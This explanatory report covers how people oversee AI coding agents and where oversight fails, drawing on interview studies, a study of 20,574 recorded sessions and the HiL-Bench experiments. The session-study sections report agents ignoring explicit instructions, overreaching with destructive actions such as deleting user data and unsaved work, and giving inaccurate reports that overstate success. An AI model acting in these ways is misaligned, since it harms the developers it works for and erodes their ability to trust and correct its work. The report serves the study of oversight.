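# Human oversight as the main way errors by AI agents are caught: how it works and where it breaks down

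## How people supervise AI agents and where mistakes can be caught

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions with tools to reach a goal a person has set. The tools let it edit files, run commands, use websites or send email. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can take dozens of steps after a single request, each building on earlier ones, while the person who made the request does something else. Agents have had their clearest impact so far in programming, through products such as Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

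Oversight is what people do before, during and after an agent's work to find and correct its errors. It includes writing instructions, approving a plan, testing a result and objecting when something looks wrong. An overseer has to judge both whether an action is dangerous and whether it is what the user wanted, which are easy to confuse. Deleting a folder is risky but may be exactly what the user asked for. A report that covers the wrong quarter is useless to the user even though it puts nobody in danger.

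### From a goal to a result

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, describe an agent as a language model joined to an action layer. The model interprets the user's goal and turns it into a plan, which the action layer carries out using tools, memory and outside services. A user who delegates to an agent hands over both the work and the judgment about how to do it. Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what the user asks for and what the agent does. They argue that each translation, from goal to plan and from plan to execution, creates its own conditions for failure.

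In an imaginary case, the owner of a small firm tells an agent to send a reminder to every customer with an overdue invoice. The agent's starting context, meaning the instructions, files and background facts it has when it begins, consists of the owner's one-sentence request, a spreadsheet of invoices and access to the firm's email account. The agent takes "overdue" in its most natural sense, past the date on the invoice. But the owner has for years allowed regular customers two extra weeks and never wrote this down. The agent's mistake about the goal is a misreading, a plausible but wrong interpretation of what the user asked for or of the situation, and nothing in the starting context could have corrected it.

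Next the agent turns the goal into a plan: open the spreadsheet, pick out the rows with a past due date and no payment, draft a message, and send it. The plan can be wrong even when the goal is clear. If the firm records bank transfers in a separate file that the plan leaves out, customers who paid by transfer will get reminders too. The agent can also make mistakes when it carries out the plan. If the spreadsheet puts the day before the month but the agent's tool reads the month first, an invoice due on 4 December becomes one due on 12 April.

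Finally the agent reports that it sent 31 reminders. Every message went out and no tool returned an error, so the mistake is a silent error, one that produces no failed test, alarm or other visible signal. The owner hears about it two days later from an irritated customer. Meanwhile the firm's accounting program has read the list of reminders and added late fees. That program is a downstream system, meaning any program, agent or person that uses the agent's output as input. If the owner had also asked for weekly follow-ups, the gap between what the agent was doing and what the firm needed would have grown with each round. A gap that opens or widens as a task goes on is called drift. The agent did nothing dangerous by the usual standards, because the owner had given it permission to send email.

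An agent can reach an acceptable result by a faulty method. Passi and Singh did fieldwork with a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary lab tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The lab normally averages the data for each fly and then averages across the flies. The agent instead took one heavily labeled fly and duplicated its data to stand in for the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's true mean, so the final numbers fell within tolerance and the task counted as a pass. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong." The team found the problem only when it reviewed the steps that had produced the numbers.

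The same researcher described a failure that is even harder to notice. The task was to label each video frame according to whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. Some of the lab's code runs in Python, which counts from zero, and some in MATLAB, which counts from one. If an agent passes data from one to the other without adjusting the numbering, every label shifts by one frame, but the code still runs and the plot looks plausible. These few examples come from one laboratory and don't show how common such errors are, but they do show that a faulty process can produce output that looks correct, and even a correct number.

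### Four kinds of oversight

A person can step in before delegating a task, during planning, while the agent works, or after it produces output. To find out what people do at each point, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used agents for professional work at least weekly, 12 of them daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The interviewers asked what developers did before, during and after an agent's run, and sorted the answers into four kinds of oversight. They acknowledge that their questions partly shaped these categories.

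Control set up in advance ("a priori control") means settings and standing instructions that limit the agent before it gets any task. One developer kept a deny list of things the agent must never delete. Another maintained a file of base instructions that explains the code repository to the agent, and considered it the most important asset. The invoice firm's two-week habit would belong in a file like that. Many products also let users require a permission prompt, a request that a person approve a specific action before the agent takes it. But several developers felt they had little real control, and some had never changed the default settings. One said the agent sometimes follows instructions and sometimes goes off on a tangent.

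Co-planning means settling the approach with the agent before it starts. Developers drafted plans with it, cut large jobs into small testable pieces, and sometimes wrote the crucial code themselves when the agent kept misunderstanding what was needed. One had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent alone with a whole project, because it would make an important technical decision in one part, lose track of it hours later, and decide differently elsewhere. This drift happened because nobody had settled those decisions.

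The developers had no settled answer to how much detail to give an agent. One noticed they were specifying that a program should be in Python when this seemed obvious. Another gave the example of a trip from X to Y with a break at T. An agent will write code for a trip that stops at T, but a good engineer would see that the program needs a setting for how long the stop lasts. Members of the biology laboratory argued over the same question. A sparse prompt exposed the agent's wrong assumptions because it had to supply the method itself, while a detailed prompt risked giving away the solution, so that success would be little evidence of what the agent could do. Having to write out every detail also removes much of the reason for delegating.

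Most of the developers never set out to follow an agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who looked mostly skimmed. They noticed trouble through rough cues, such as a run that took abnormally long. One had found that after half an hour or an hour, an agent would begin to do things nobody had asked for. Correcting an agent midway often failed, so one developer would instead stop it, rewrite the prompt and start over. The paper suggests that developers may have watched so little because the tasks were small. On production software, a typical run lasted between a few dozen seconds and a minute, which left little to watch. On longer runs, a person may have help from a monitor, an automated check that is often another AI model. A monitor watches the agent's actions or output and can flag, block or escalate them. Escalating means handing a decision to a person instead of letting the agent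 continue.

The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards. One read and approved every line, because colleagues make decisions in meetings that depend on somebody knowing exactly how the code works. Another was content to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype meant only for a demonstration. Review is slow because the reviewer did not write the code. One developer who wanted to change a font size spent quite some time working out how the agent's code was structured. When the agent fixes one thing, it may also change others, so everything has to be reviewed again after each round of corrections.

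### The shortcuts developers take

The developers responded by taking shortcuts in review, and Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four. One is to read the agent's plan and assume that the work followed it. This can miss errors like the one in the fly experiment, where a sensible plan to average across flies would not have shown a reviewer that the agent skipped a step.

A second shortcut is to treat passed tests as proof that the code is correct. One developer had the agent run the tests and show the results, because results are much quicker to read than code. Another said nobody would need to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the product manager or designer wanted. But a test checks only what its author thought to specify. If an agent misreads the task and writes both the code and the tests from that misreading, the tests will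 pass even though the code is wrong. Several of the developers said the shortcut is only as good as the tests.

Developers also skimmed, for example by looking over the names and inputs of new functions before passing code on, or by asking the agent to draw a diagram of a large change. They tended to trust the agent most in the areas they knew least. One developer, who had known the programming language Go for about a month, shipped a feature in it after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt safer when they agreed, which is reasonable only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

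Passi and Singh defend these habits as necessary adaptations to an impossible workload, and they have a point about the workload. They cite Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. A user auditing the answer would have had to read 7,230 words. But the shortcuts don't necessarily catch enough errors just because full review is impractical, and the interviews could not measure whether they do. The interviews also could not establish how often developers correct agents, which requires records of actual sessions.

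The sample also has limits. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, who had not planned this but found that confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. The five participants from outside Microsoft reported similar experiences. Nearly all participants had generous budgets and early access to new tools. They mostly gave agents small tasks, so the study provides the least evidence about long runs, where an early misreading has the most time to spread. Passi is an author of both this study and the Data & Society primer, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between separate teams would be.

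### Why the check falls to people

People are the default check largely because the user knows what they wanted, while a test or monitor can only compare the agent's work with what somebody has written down or the system can infer. Relying on users is also easier for builders. Passi and Singh observe that a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what an agent has done. The law relies on people too. The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14* as amended to July 2026, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to deliver them in a form that enables overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. As of December 2026, the rule does not yet apply.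 The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026, lists missing technical standards as one reason for the postponement. Systems already on the market by the starting date come under the rule only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

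Article 14 lists understanding and monitoring alongside the stop button, but Passi and Singh would put them first. They argue that intervening does little good unless the overseer understands the system, can see what it is doing and has control over how it works. In the agents they have observed, builders mostly provide ways to intervene and neglect knowledge and observation, which overseers need to tell when to intervene.

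Concern about how well people can supervise automated systems is much older than AI agents. In "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process leaves the human operator with two jobs: monitoring the system, and taking over or calling someone more experienced when it fails. Both need skill, but automation removes the routine work that kept the skill alive. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may drift toward the novice's performance, and will have to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes Bainbridge's remark that taking away the easy parts of a task can make the difficult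 parts harder. Monitoring suffers too because, as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) puts it, unskilled supervisors would not know what they were looking at.

The parallel with agents is good but incomplete. Bainbridge's operators had to steady a physical process while it ran, but a programmer who finds a fault can usually stop, reread and think. Losing manual control therefore matters less than losing understanding, which is what the interviewed developers complained of. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary on Bainbridge's paper, notes that Bainbridge assumed people had once done every automated task themselves. Agents, however, let people supervise work they have never been able to do. The developer who shipped a feature in Go, for example, had hardly any skill in the language to lose. Passi and Singh add that a very reliable agent may be harder to oversee than an unreliable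 one, since long stretches of good work make people complacent. This is plausible and fits Bainbridge's argument, though the primer includes no measurement of it.

### The arithmetic of layers and delays

If no single check is dependable, using several can help, but how much depends on whether they miss the same errors. Suppose three checks are used to catch an agent's errors before they affect the outside world: a person approves the plan, a set of tests runs, and a person reviews the result. Suppose also that each check catches half of all errors, a figure invented for illustration. If the checks are independent, meaning that an error missed by one is no more likely to be missed by the next, then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, of errors get through. If all three miss exactly the same half, 50% get through, and the second and third checks catch nothing new.

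Most real arrangements probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a quarter of all errors are invisible to every check, and three checks work independently on the rest, each catching two thirds of them. Each check still catches half of all errors, but the share that gets past all three is 0.25 + 0.75 × (1/3)³, or about 28%. That is more than twice the share for fully independent checks, and adding more checks of the same kind could never bring it below 25%.

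The invoice firm example shows how checks might share a blind spot. The owner glances at a plan that mentions customers "past the due date" and approves it. A test confirms that every recipient's due date has passed. A reviewer compares the list with the spreadsheet and finds no discrepancy. All three have checked the work against the same wrong idea of "overdue". Asking a colleague who handles the regular customers would have done more to catch the mistake than checking the spreadsheet again. The overlap between human and automated checks has to be measured in practice, and the 12.5% figure is safe to use only once someone has shown that the checks do not overlap.

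Checks also differ in when they happen. Detection delay is the time, or number of steps, between an error and the moment someone notices it. In a second illustration, an agent makes an error at step 3 and a person finds it at step 40. The delay is 37 steps, and everything from step 4 to step 40 is in doubt. Some of those steps may be fine because they never used the faulty result, but somebody has to work out which. A check at step 5 would have left only two steps to review. This supports the interviewed developers' preference for small tasks, because a short run limits the delay even if nobody watches it. The step count also omits effects outside the run. If the agent emailed a price list to a supplier at step 12, the user can redo steps 4 to 40, but the supplier will still have the wrong prices.

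## Who corrects coding agents: a study of 20,574 recorded sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analyzed 20,574 recorded sessions from 1,639 code repositories to learn what goes wrong between developers and agents, what the consequences are, and who corrects the problems. They found that 91.49% of visible fixes came after a developer objected. Because of how the researchers collected their cases, this figure does not show that people catch about nine errors in ten.

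Most of the sessions, 14,789, came from SpecStory, a tool that exports conversations with coding agents as text files, which some developers keep in public repositories. These sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026. The other 5,785 came from an early release of SWE-chat, a dataset that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) built from logs that developers had agreed to publish. Across both sources, about 12,200 sessions took place in a code editor such as Cursor, where the chat sits beside the files. The other 8,300 or so, mostly with Claude Code, took place on the command line, where the developer types requests into a terminal.

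### How an AI model found the episodes

Tang and colleagues counted a failure only when a developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and only when the complaint concerned something the developer had asked for or evidently meant. The AI model GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because an objection in message 8 may make sense only alongside a request in message 3. It then recorded each failure with supporting quotations.

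This produced 29,896 records, many of them wrong. When the researchers inspected 100, they found that the model sometimes criticized agents for conduct the developer had never complained about, or for things the log could not show. So they had GPT-5.4 recheck every record and reject those that the quotations did not support, which left 16,118 episodes, or 53.9% of the original records. In more than a third of the rejected records, the model had accused an agent of skipping work that the agent might have done outside the visible chat.

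Two experts then read 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% of them genuine. If that rate holds for all 16,118 episodes, around 1,100 of them are false alarms. The experts also rated how completely the model had covered 30 sessions, and the average score was 1.77 out of 2.

GPT-5.4 also classified every episode, and the researchers compared its labels with their own on a sample of 100. It matched them 84% of the time on the form of the failure and 96% on whether the conversation showed a fix, but only 72% on cause and 64% on the severity of the damage. The study's findings about why failures happened are therefore less reliable than those about what form they took and whether they were fixed. A better model might not help much with cause, since the two human annotators agreed on it in only 65% of cases.

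### Seven forms of failure

The table shows the share of episodes with each form of failure. The columns add up to more than 100% because about 30% of episodes had more than one.

| Form | Example | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken constraint | Marks tasks as done without the approval the developer required | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread intent | Builds infinite scroll when the developer wanted pages | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
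| Inaccurate self-report | Announces that a feature is complete when it fails on first use | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Faulty implementation | Writes a test that expects the wrong year | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Blames old settings for errors in the code | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Overreach | Edits files when the developer wanted an explanation | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
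| Malformed command | Uses the syntax of a different command-line program | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

A broken constraint means the agent disregarded something the developer said outright. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them to stop. Another turned a small change to one database column into a full migration. In one of the worst cases, a developer wanted to let users log in without a password. The agent's changes to the cloud configuration replaced the store of user accounts and destroyed the existing users' data, and its next changes would have deleted the store again.

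The study attributed 73.68% of broken constraints to "instruction-following failure", a leftover category for cases where the instruction was clear and nothing in the conversation explains the lapse. This category mostly restates the problem. The cause is more informative for another 4.91%, where the agent followed its usual habits instead of the instruction, for example by adding checks for rare cases to a script that the developer wanted kept minimal.

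Misread intent is the type of error closest to what went wrong at the imaginary invoice firm. One developer, working on a web page of trending memes, asked, "could we paginate?" Pagination usually means dividing a long list into pages with buttons to move between them. The agent agreed but built infinite scroll, which loads more items as the visitor scrolls down. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent replied that there was no need to navigate manually. The code was not obviously broken, and infinite scroll is a reasonable way to handle a long list, but the developer noticed the mistake when looking for a button.

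GPT-5.4 traced the error to a gap in the request like this one in 44.10% of the misread-intent episodes, or roughly 1,900 cases. The agent could have asked which kind of pagination the developer meant, but agents seldom do. In the newer and larger release of SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. A turn is one user message and the agent's response.

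The 44.10% does not measure how risky it is to leave things out of a request. Nearly every request leaves something unsaid, and when the agent guesses right, nobody objects and the case is not recorded as an episode. A gap is also much easier to spot once somebody has complained about the result. Experiments with deliberately incomplete instructions, such as those using the benchmark HiL-Bench, avoid both problems because the researchers know beforehand what is missing.

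An agent can also mistake a question for a request to change something. One developer asked why slide 2 of a presentation was showing in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the slides to a 4:3 shape, which it called portrait. The developer had only been asking for the reason and wanted the whole presentation in 16:9 landscape. GPT-5.4 labeled this episode both overreach and misread intent, and it gave both labels to 39.29% of overreach cases.

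In a wrong diagnosis, the agent misreads the situation rather than the request. In one case, a developer pasted in build errors that named particular files, and the agent answered that those files did not exist in the project and blamed outdated settings. The developer ran the build again and got the same errors in the same files. In 41.01% of wrong diagnoses, the agent had acted before looking at enough of the project.

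### When the agent's own report is wrong

Inaccurate self-reports weaken oversight more directly than the other failures, because many developers rely on an agent's account of its work to decide what to review. In one session, a developer asked the agent to check item by item that a task was finished and working. The agent reported that all ten parts were in place, but when the developer tried the feature, it failed because the database lacked a required column.

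Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, followed up these cases, keeping those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69.3% overstated success. In their main example, a developer reported that a program could not find its database tables. The agent added code to create them and said this ensured they would exist, but the same errors came back after a restart. The new code had been discarding every database command because each block began with a comment. The agent's claim was more believable because it had made a real change.

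Sorting out such a claim took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. This excludes the time the user spent reading and thinking, so the total time was longer.

### What the episodes cost and who fixed them

In 90.50% of the 16,118 episodes, the developer lost only time, effort or trust. The agent damaged code or another system in 1,372 episodes (8.51%), and in 11 of those the damage was hard to reverse. One agent finalized a software release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work.

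The exact split between severity levels is uncertain because GPT-5.4 got severity wrong more often than any other label. When Tang and colleagues ran the whole procedure on 500 sessions with a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, the two models' labels differed mainly on whether an episode had wasted only effort or had also caused reversible damage. The researchers report that hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2% with either model. Such damage therefore appears uncommon, though 2% would be almost 30 times the 0.07% in the main results.

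The conversations rarely show how an episode ended. A fix is visible in 1,504 of them, or 9.33%, and these are the denominator for the figures on who made the correction:

| How the fix came about | Share of visible fixes | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fixed the problem after the developer objected | 91.49% | 1,376 |
| The developer took over | 5.52% | 83 |
| The agent fixed the problem unprompted | 2.99% | 45 |

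Some of the other 90.67% may also have been resolved. Developers who get a working fix tend to move on without saying so, while those whose problem persists have a reason to write again. The 1,376 fixes that followed an objection make up about 8.5% of all episodes.

Tang and colleagues argue that developers do the work of correcting errors before these can spread into the project or beyond it, so the low rate of damage depends on their attention. The figures are consistent with this, but damage could also be rare because most programming tasks touch only local files, which version control makes easy to restore. The study has no sessions without a developer, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

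### Errors missing from the count

An episode enters the data only if a developer objects, so the count leaves out errors that the agent repaired before anyone complained, errors that the developer repaired without comment, and errors that nobody noticed. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and repairs 60 of them while it is still working. The developer objects to 15, deletes the bad code without comment in 10 cases, and never notices the other 15. Tang and colleagues' method could record only the 15 objections, so nearly every visible fix in the data would follow an objection. The recorded result would be the same if the developer had missed 150 errors instead of 15.

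Turn-taking in a chat also raises the figure. After an agent reports that it is finished, it does nothing until the next message arrives, so if that message is an objection, the agent has had no chance to find the error unprompted.

Some objections also required no judgment from the developer. In one episode, an agent on a Windows computer joined two commands with a symbol that PowerShell, the command-line program in use, did not accept. The developer replied with only the error message, and the agent then ran the commands separately. This counts as a correction after pushback, although PowerShell detected the error and the developer only passed the message on. An agent that could read the output itself would not have needed the developer's help.

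The 91.49% supports the narrower conclusion that when a developer objected and the conversation shows a fix, the agent had hardly ever begun that fix unprompted. To find out how many errors people catch, researchers would need to know about the errors that drew no objection, and several other studies provide partial evidence.

Agents repair many of their own errors while they work. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, found that 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error. Tang and colleagues would have missed most such repairs, so their 2.99% figure greatly understates how often agents correct themselves.

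But agents are much worse at finding errors in work they regard as finished. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop software features over successive stages, agents that had failed one stage did not notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. This is probably because a failed command produces a message the agent can respond to, while an error that passes the agent's own tests does not. Tang and colleagues' data fit this explanation. Among malformed commands with a visible fix, which usually produce an immediate error message, agents corrected 20.21% unprompted, compared with 2.99% for all forms of error together.

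Objecting to an agent's mistake does help, at least in a controlled test. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 consecutive requests drawn from real software projects. When an agent failed a request, telling it once that the work was wrong and giving it one chance to repair it raised the completion rate for chains from 51% to 59%, though 41% still failed. The message came from a check built into the benchmark, so a good enough automatic test can do some of what developers do by complaining.

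Evidence on unnoticed errors is less reassuring about human oversight. Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 435 work reports from SWE-chat, at most one per session, and compared each with the record of what the agent had done. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), counting claims whether or not the user had objected. By contrast, Tang and colleagues found about 3,640 inaccurate self-reports in 20,574 sessions, fewer than one for every five sessions.

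The two rates are not directly comparable, because Yang and colleagues sampled only SWE-chat and also counted claims that went beyond the evidence, some of which may have been true. Even so, sampling one report per session found false or unsupported claims about twice as often as searching whole sessions for complaints. Many of these claims probably drew no objection.

One reason may be that the agents' reports leave out information users would need to notice a failure and object. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much readers could find out about the state of 37 coding tasks, including failed attempts and unresolved risks. Readers with the full record recovered 92.7% of the information, compared with 52.0% for readers with only the agents' reports.

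Ordinary chatbot use shows more directly how often users stay silent about failures. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI model examine 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations with a failure, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The failure was plainly visible in only 12%, and the rest were mixed.

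These percentages should not be applied to coding agents. The models were older, and most of the conversations consisted of a single user message, after which some people left. In conversations with more than one user message, the invisible share was 50%. Running code also exposes some errors that would go unnoticed in an essay.

How often people object also depends on their experience. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) found that 85.6% of failures were invisible among the least fluent users of AI, compared with 22.1% among the most fluent, who push back and refine more. The most fluent users had more failures in total, so a count of complaints can be a misleading measure of quality. Developers who record and publish their agent sessions are probably nearer the fluent end, so less practiced users would likely object to fewer of the same errors.

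### How often users object, and how much code they keep

The newer release of SWE-chat, from September 2026, has almost 18,000 sessions and gives a different view of how much developers intervene. In its Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after it had finished in another 45.7%, for a total of 50.2%. The total was 44% in the first release, from April 2026.

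Published rates of pushback are hard to interpret without their definitions. Baumann and colleagues found pushback in half of all turns, but this is not an error rate, because they count messages in which users change their minds about what they want, as well as corrections, rejections and reports that something does not work. A small AI model labeled the messages, and it agreed with human judgment on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases. Tang and colleagues, who required quoted evidence and a real obstacle to the developer's progress, found only 0.051 episodes per user turn on the command line. Some of the gap arises because one episode can include several objections.

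Switches from planning to carrying out the plan make up only 0.1% of Claude Code's actions, but 14.7% of user interruptions come right after one. Some users evidently read the plan and stop the agent before it has changed any code, when errors are easiest to correct.

The code that users discard gives some idea of the corrections they make without telling the agent. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of the lines agents wrote survived in the code developers saved to the project, while users deleted 29.8%. The researchers checked 100 of these deletions by hand, and 92 had not reappeared in any form. Users may have made many of the deletions without objecting in the chat, where Tang and colleagues would have had to look for corrections. But people also delete working code they no longer need, so the deleted share is not an error rate.

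The survival figure was 44.3% in April. The improvement may reflect better agents, but the dataset also grew from 205 repositories to 707, and the share of sessions from Claude Code fell from 85% to 68.8%. Survival is also an imperfect measure of quality. It was highest, at 65.0%, in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the saved code, and Baumann and colleagues point out that these users may just have looked less closely.

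The worst sessions may be missing from the data, because the logging tool does not publish a session if the developer gives up on the agent's work and saves nothing. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 10% of all sessions had ended this way and each scored zero, the average success rating would drop from 73.2 to 65.9 out of 100.

### Editors, command lines and change over time

Tang and colleagues found 0.132 episodes per user turn in editors, more than twice the 0.051 on the command line. Developers in an editor tend to work closely with the agent in short exchanges, while those on the command line more often hand over a larger task. Developers who watch closely see more to object to, so the higher rate in editors doesn't necessarily mean that agents there make more errors.

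Damage was slightly less common in command-line episodes than in editor episodes, but it more often extended beyond the immediate task. When damage occurred, it affected something outside the project, such as a live website or another online service, in 7.82% of command-line cases (about 34 of 435) and 1.60% of editor cases (about 15 of 937), though both counts are small. It affected parts of the project beyond the immediate task in 31.03% of command-line cases and 12.70% of editor cases. Command-line agents more often deploy software and call outside services, and a developer cannot always undo the results by restoring a file.

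The settings also differ in which agents people use and what they ask for, so the comparison cannot show that the command line causes the difference. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the SpecStory sessions to rule out a difference between the two datasets. The main contrasts remained. In those sessions, for example, broken constraints made up 44.75% of command-line episodes and 32.26% of editor episodes.

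A session was also more likely to have at least one episode if the previous session in the same repository had one (51.9%, compared with 33.6% if it did not). This may be partly because errors stayed in the code, and partly because some projects are difficult or some developers complain readily.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user turn fell by about 0.008 a month on a straight-line estimate. Agents improved over this period, but part of the fall may be due to command-line sessions, which have a lower rate and are concentrated in the later months.

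The mix of failures also changed. Faulty implementations, wrong diagnoses and overreach became a smaller share of episodes, while broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports became a larger share. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may favor working code and answers that sound finished because these are easier to measure than honesty about the work or respect for a developer's instructions. They did not test this explanation.

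The rise in broken constraints is better established than the rise in inaccurate self-reports, because it is statistically significant in editors and on the command line separately. Inaccurate self-reports also trend upward in both settings, but neither trend is significant, so the overall rise may come largely from the growing number of command-line sessions, where such reports are more common. Both figures are shares of a shrinking total, so developers could be seeing fewer false reports per turn than before even as the share grows.

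## When the instructions leave something out: the HiL-Bench experiments

Many of the misreadings that Tang and colleagues collected started with something the developer had left out. An agent that notices such a gap can ask about it, but agents usually guess. This may be partly because of how companies test their models. An ordinary benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models, gives complete instructions and checks only the final result. If a requirement is missing by accident, an agent that guesses correctly scores as well as one that had good grounds for its answer. An agent that stops to ask usually scores nothing, because nobody is there to reply. Guessing among three equally plausible readings of a request earns the point a third of the time, so a model trained on these scores would learn to guess.

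Many gaps also appear only after work has begun. A request for a list of overcrowded schools seems complete until the agent opens the database and finds no definition of "overcrowded". By then the agent is in the middle of the job, and it can carry on by picking a plausible cutoff.

### Tasks that nobody can finish by guessing

*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask when they should, using tasks that leading models could already do but with part of the information removed. The researchers work at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers. Half of the 300 tasks are changes to real software projects, and half are questions the agent must answer by writing a database query.

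Each task has three to five gaps, for a total of 1,131. In 476 of them a necessary fact is missing, like the definition of "overcrowded". Another 408 are ambiguous. One request mentions a "dominance rating", for example, which could refer to several columns of numbers. The other 247 are contradictions, such as a request for patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric.

Reviewers rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as three retries after a failed connection, and made sure the missing information appeared nowhere in the files. The researchers then checked automatically that models that could not ask questions failed each task at least 95% of the time, and that at least one model solved it about 90% of the time when given all the missing information. A failure on these tasks therefore usually means that the agent did not get the information,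 not that the work was too hard. But the checks also ensure that guessing almost never works, which is not true of everyday requests, so HiL-Bench scores are a poor measure of how often agents go wrong in ordinary use.

The agent can ask a simulated person questions. Another AI model, Llama 3.3 70B, plays this person and has a list of the gaps and their answers. If a question targets one of the gaps, the model returns the prepared answer. Otherwise it replies only "irrelevant question", even if the question was on the right topic but too broad. When the researchers compared the model's decisions with human judgments, they found that it wrongly rejected about 9% of valid questions.

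### Most gaps are hidden at the start

On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 63% of the gaps when the researchers gave it full access to the database and its documentation, but only 11% when it had just the task text and the question tool. The drop was smallest for contradictions, where the two conflicting statements often both appear in the request.

This test covers one model and one type of task. It also counts questions asked rather than gaps noticed, so the agent may have noticed more gaps than it asked about. Still, the difference is large enough to limit how much planning with the agent beforehand can be expected to help. When a person approves a plan before the agent has opened the database, most of the gaps are still hidden, and the same is true when the agent asks its questions at the start. Users also change their minds partway through, which no opening question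 can anticipate.

### How Ask-F1 scores questions

An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, so HiL-Bench also scores the questions themselves. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap. Recall is the share of the gaps that the agent resolves with at least one relevant question. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

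The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which hit four different gaps. Its precision is 4/50, or 8%, and its recall is 4/5, or 80%. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%, while the ordinary average would be 44%. An agent that asks only one question, which hits a gap, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%, so its Ask-F1 is 33.3%. Both agents would fail the task, because a correct solution needs all five answers.

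### What happened when agents had to decide

The table shows how the four models in the original experiment did. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeds in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Type of task | Solved with all information | Solved when it had to decide whether to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% |
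| GPT-5.4 Pro | Database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Software | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% |

The published figures are not entirely consistent. Another set of results from the same researchers lists Opus 4.6 at 39% on database tasks and 9% on software tasks, so differences of a few points mean little. The 75% to 89% range that Elfeki and colleagues report for full information matches the average of the two task types, so it doesn't show how much lower some models scored on software.

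GPT-5.3-Codex gained almost nothing from the question tool. It scored 5% on database tasks, no better than the highest score that models without the tool reached during task selection. It asked an average of one question per database task, although each task had about four gaps.

An agent that asks fairly good questions still fails often, because a single unresolved gap is enough to ruin the result. If an agent finds each of four gaps 62% of the time, and the gaps are independent, it finds all four in about 15% of attempts (0.62⁴). It has about a 38% chance of finding all four in at least one of three attempts. This matches Opus 4.6's score on database tasks, but partly by luck, since real gaps are not independent and finding them all does not guarantee a correct query.

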